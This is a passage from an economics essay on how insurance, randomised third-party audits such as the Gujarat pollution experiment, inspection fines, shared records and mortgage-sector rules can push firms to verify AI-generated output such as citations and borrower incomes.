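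An insurance exclusion can encourage checking or leave victims without full compensation, depending on the firm's assets. A firm that can pay $20,000 would now bear the whole loss, so the check would be worth $57 to it and it would start checking. A firm with only $5,000 to lose would value the check at $14.25 and skip it, and the victim would recover at most $5,000 of the $20,000 loss. The exclusion therefore works worst for firms with few assets, where insurance was most needed.

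Asking firms whether they have a policy on AI use is a start, but a careless firm can also answer yes. Insurers would do better to ask for the results of an independent re-check and set the premium accordingly. They have published little about whether firms that check more pay lower premiums. If careful and careless firms pay the same premium, insurance weakens the incentive to check.

### The Gujarat experiment

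The best evidence on inspection comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, certain factories there have had to choose and pay a private auditor, who visits three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 factories over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

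They randomly placed about half the factories in the new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
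- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

The other factories kept the old system. They paid about $480 on average for an audit that should have cost roughly $800 at a typical textile plant, so auditors had probably not taken some of the readings they reported. In any market for checking, a price below the cost of the work is a useful warning sign that some checks may have been skipped.

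The repeat readings confirmed the suspicion. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, with 73% of all factories just below it. But the colleges found that 59% of factories exceeded it. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the difference did not come only from better auditors joining the new system.

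Factories also polluted less, with average pollution falling by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. This makes sense because more honest reports changed behaviour only where someone acted on them, and the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. It issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was up to one and a half times the limit.

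The size of the effect on pollution is less certain than the size of the effect on reporting. A few extremely dirty factories in the old system contributed a lot to the average, and limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those extreme readings were genuine. They also tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per factory against costs of $1,300, although the cost estimate excludes some of what factories spent on reducing pollution.

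In 2015, Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state, using software so that officials couldn't influence the choice. India followed with national rules in August 2025. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* notes that the national rules also assign auditors at random, but let a government officer's findings override an auditor's and don't require anyone to publish the audit. The override could undo some of the independence that random assignment provides if officials are under pressure to protect a factory.

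### Which part would work for AI output

The experiment tested all four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed, but two other comparisons offer some clues. When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. Auditors who had recently had a reading re-checked also became more accurate at factories still under the old system, presumably because they realised re-checks could happen there too. Neither comparison was part of the random assignment, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

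Random assignment and central payment matter most where the client wants the error, as when a factory owner wants a falsely low pollution reading. They would suit the verification of borrowers' incomes for lenders and audits where the client wants flattering accounts, but would do much less for court filings.

Assignment can also be expensive. In the earlier audit example, a new auditor spent $100,000 learning the client's business. Changing auditors every year would repeat that cost each time, while a five-year assignment would reduce it to an average of $20,000 a year. For this reason, Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial audits. If AI cuts the cost of learning the business, shorter assignments become more practical.

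Re-checks against original records are probably the most useful part for AI output in general, since they can expose careless mistakes as well as deliberate ones. They are also simpler than in Gujarat, where pollution could change between visits, because a published judgment will usually be unchanged two weeks later.

Accuracy pay would transfer less well. Twenty re-checks will almost certainly find at least one error if 29% of readings are false, but they have only about an 18% chance of finding one if 1% of citations are wrong, so luck would determine most of the bonuses. Planted errors could solve this, as they can for a firm's own reviewers.

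### How many items to re-check

An inspector's random re-checks can deter a firm in the same way as a buyer's. Suppose the inspector re-checks a share s of the citations and fines the firm an amount F for each wrong one. If this penalty comes on top of the existing one, the firm checks when

c < e × d × (p × L + s × F).

In the citation example, s × F has to exceed about $1,660. The inspector could instead fine the firm for each missing check, whether or not the citation was wrong. The firm then checks when s × F exceeds $15.75, which is the $30 cost of a check minus the $14.25 the firm already gains from it.

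| Share re-checked | Fine needed per wrong citation | Fine needed per missing check |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $166,000 | $1,575 |
| 5% | $33,200 | $315 |
| 20% | $8,300 | $79 |

Fines for missing checks can be much smaller than fines for errors, because the inspector doesn't have to wait for a rare error. A small firm could pay $315 but not $166,000. The penalty also stays effective as AI improves, as with audit inspections. But an inspector can't easily tell a careful check from a careless one, and a firm would keep making checks after they stopped being worthwhile. A sensible inspector would both look for evidence of checking and compare a sample of citations with the originals.

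Re-checking 5% of 10,000 citations at $30 each costs $15,000. If the error rate is 1% and the inspection makes the firm check every citation, the combined gain to all parties is $270,000 before subtracting the cost of the inspection.

Deliberate deception is easier to deter than carelessness, because a person who forges a record knows that it is false. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) show that, leaving aside the cost of preparing the report, misreporting stops paying once the chance of detection reaches V ÷ (V + L), where V is the gain from going undetected and L is the penalty if caught. For a $3,000 commission, that chance is 10% if the penalty is $27,000 and 20% if it is $12,000.

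Bańka and Chudziak also simulated a trader and a risk manager with language models. The trader had to submit specific claims that the manager could test, such as whether a risk was within the limit. Bad approvals stayed rare at every audit rate, so the simulation is little help in deciding how often to inspect. It better supports requiring testable claims, for example by having a broker link each income figure to the record it came from.

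Inspection suits markets where errors surface late or the firm has few assets. It fails if firms know which files the inspector will choose, or if the inspector reads the firm's own paperwork instead of the original records. One sign of failure is an unusual cluster of results just inside a limit, as with the pollution readings in Gujarat. In its planned review, ASIC could look for a similar cluster of incomes just above lenders' minimums.

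Delay also weakens inspection. If a firm discounts the future by 12% a year, a $20,000 penalty five years away is worth about $11,300 to it today. The UK audit regulator, the FRC (2026), has revised its enforcement procedure partly to reach outcomes sooner.

### Making checks cheaper

Suppose a free court database cuts the cost of checking a citation from $30 to $10. The firm's $14.25 gain from checking now exceeds the cost, so it checks without any new penalty. For 10,000 citations, the cost to everyone falls from $600,000 to $130,000, which would justify spending a lot on the database. Cheaper records also help when firms compete on speed, if they make checks faster.

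A firm has no financial reason to make even a $1 check if nobody ever traces errors back to the firm. Shared records also create shared mistakes, as when both main legal databases briefly included an invented decision. If many unrelated firms make the same error at once, the likely cause is a source they share.

A shared tool's effect on checking depends on which work it reduces. Wolak (2026), in *MISMO launches FRAME AI governance toolkit*, describes templates, inventories and risk tools that a US mortgage standards body released in June for lenders, servicers and vendors. These should reduce the work of documenting how a company manages AI, but not the work of calling a borrower's employer, so they may do little for checking unless companies spend the time saved on it.

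### Duties that bind every firm

A duty to check that applies to every firm is most useful where careful firms lose work to faster ones. In the race for a $3,000 commission, both brokers skipped the check, even though each expected to lose $600 if they won with an unchecked file. Both would have earned more if both had checked.

Suppose a regulator adds an expected fine for each winning file that a broker didn't check. If both brokers already check, an expected fine of $900 is enough to keep them checking. If neither does, it takes $2,400 to get one to start alone. At an inspection rate of 10%, the actual fines would have to be $9,000 and $24,000. A credible starting date can help, because the smaller fine is enough for a broker who expects the rival to comply. The regulator could also inspect heavily at first and less once checking has become normal.

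Most US mortgage rules on AI require lenders to manage their systems, and fewer require them to check the output. One of the more specific is the federal quality-control rule for automated valuations, which took effect on October 1, 2025. It covers models that lenders and certain other companies use to value a borrower's main home. These companies must have controls designed to give a high level of confidence in the estimates, protect against data manipulation, avoid conflicts of interest, test random samples and comply with anti-discrimination law. The rule lets each company decide how large a sample to test, and it doesn't cover income calculations.

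Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's rules are broader, covering AI across a lender's work on the loans they buy. ABA Banking Journal's *Freddie Mac issues guidelines for AI use by mortgage companies* (2025) reports that Freddie Mac added requirements and best practices on transparency and accountability to its guide, effective March 3, 2026. Fannie Mae issued its *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) in April, and it took effect on August 6, according to Cooley's *Fannie Mae Issues AI/ML Governance Framework for Sellers and Servicers* (2026). Fannie Mae's *Servicing Policy Communications* page shows an update on October 21. In July, Fannie Mae's *Lender Letter 26-05* (2026) extended the framework to lenders that finance apartment buildings, effective late October.

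As issued in April, the framework requires lenders to have written policies on AI, name someone to review them at least once a year, and hold vendors to equally protective standards. Lenders must also tell Fannie Mae on request which AI they use, why, and with what safeguards. The April text doesn't require anyone to compare an AI-calculated income with the payslip. Risk management is to be "based on the lender's risk tolerance", which naturally reflects the lender's own losses, not the harm to borrowers or anyone else. A lender could therefore comply with the framework and still check too little.

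These rules carry a strong threat. Best Law Firms' *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders* stresses that they affect a lender's ability to sell its loans, which many nonbank lenders depend on. But cutting off a lender is so severe that lenders may not expect it over a few bad income figures. Smaller penalties for errors found when files are re-checked would be more credible.

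Duties elsewhere vary in how directly they address the output. Florida requires lawyers to verify each authority they cite in a filing. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that assess borrowers' creditworthiness. That oversight will help only if the person responsible has the time and records to find the system's mistakes.

### Objections to a duty to check

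Critics fear, with good reason, that reviewers will just tick a box, since it is easier to require a signature than careful attention. The best reply is to measure what the review achieves. A regulator could plant errors and require firms to find, say, 80% of them, leaving each firm to decide how.

Small firms can fairly complain that paperwork costs them more per loan. If writing policies and reviewing vendors costs $20,000 a year, that adds $100 per loan for a lender that makes 200 loans a year but only $2 for one that makes 10,000. Shared templates can reduce this difference, and regulators can excuse small firms from some of the paperwork. Excusing them from checking is harder to defend, because a false income in a small firm's file does as much harm as one in a large firm's.

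Such costs can also protect incumbents by keeping new firms out. Large firms may even support a rule because they already comply and their smaller rivals don't. Little is lost when a rule excludes a firm that can survive only by skipping worthwhile checks, but insurance and asset requirements can also exclude small, careful firms. One solution is to let each firm choose among posting a bond, buying insurance and accepting more frequent inspections, in which case a careful newcomer should prefer the inspections.

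A duty to check can also become wasteful as AI improves. Once the AI gets only 0.3% of citations wrong, requiring a check of every citation raises total costs by $129,000 per 10,000 citations compared with no checking. This is a strong objection to fixed rules but not to duties in general. A rule could require firms to test a random sample regularly and check everything only when the estimated error rate is high enough for checking to lower total costs. In the citation example, that threshold is about 0.53%.

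Many markets will need more than one remedy. A duty to check needs inspections to enforce it, and inspections work only if the firm can pay the penalty. The table gives a starting point for each condition.

| Market condition | Remedy to try first | How it can fail | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors surface quickly and the firm can pay | Damages equal to harm divided by the chance of being caught | Courts misjudge how often errors escape | Obvious errors become rare but subtle ones don't |
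| The firm has few assets | Compulsory insurance, if the insurer can observe checking; otherwise inspection | The insurer charges careful and careless firms the same | Premiums don't change after good or bad re-checks |
| Harm surfaces late or falls on many people | Random re-checks against original records | Inspectors rely on the firm's own paperwork | Files look complete but independent re-checks find errors |
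| The client gains from the error | Independent assignment and payment of the checker, with re-checks | The client influences the choice of checker or the re-check | Results cluster just inside a limit |
| The first firm to finish wins | A common duty to check, with inspections | Firms document reviews that catch little | Reviewers miss planted errors |
| Checking needs expensive records | Shared databases or direct access to official records | Firms still have no reason to look, or the source is wrong | Few firms use the records, or many make the same error |
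| AI errors have become rare and do little harm | Regular sampling in place of universal checks | The error rate rises between samples | Errors reported by outsiders exceed what the samples predict |
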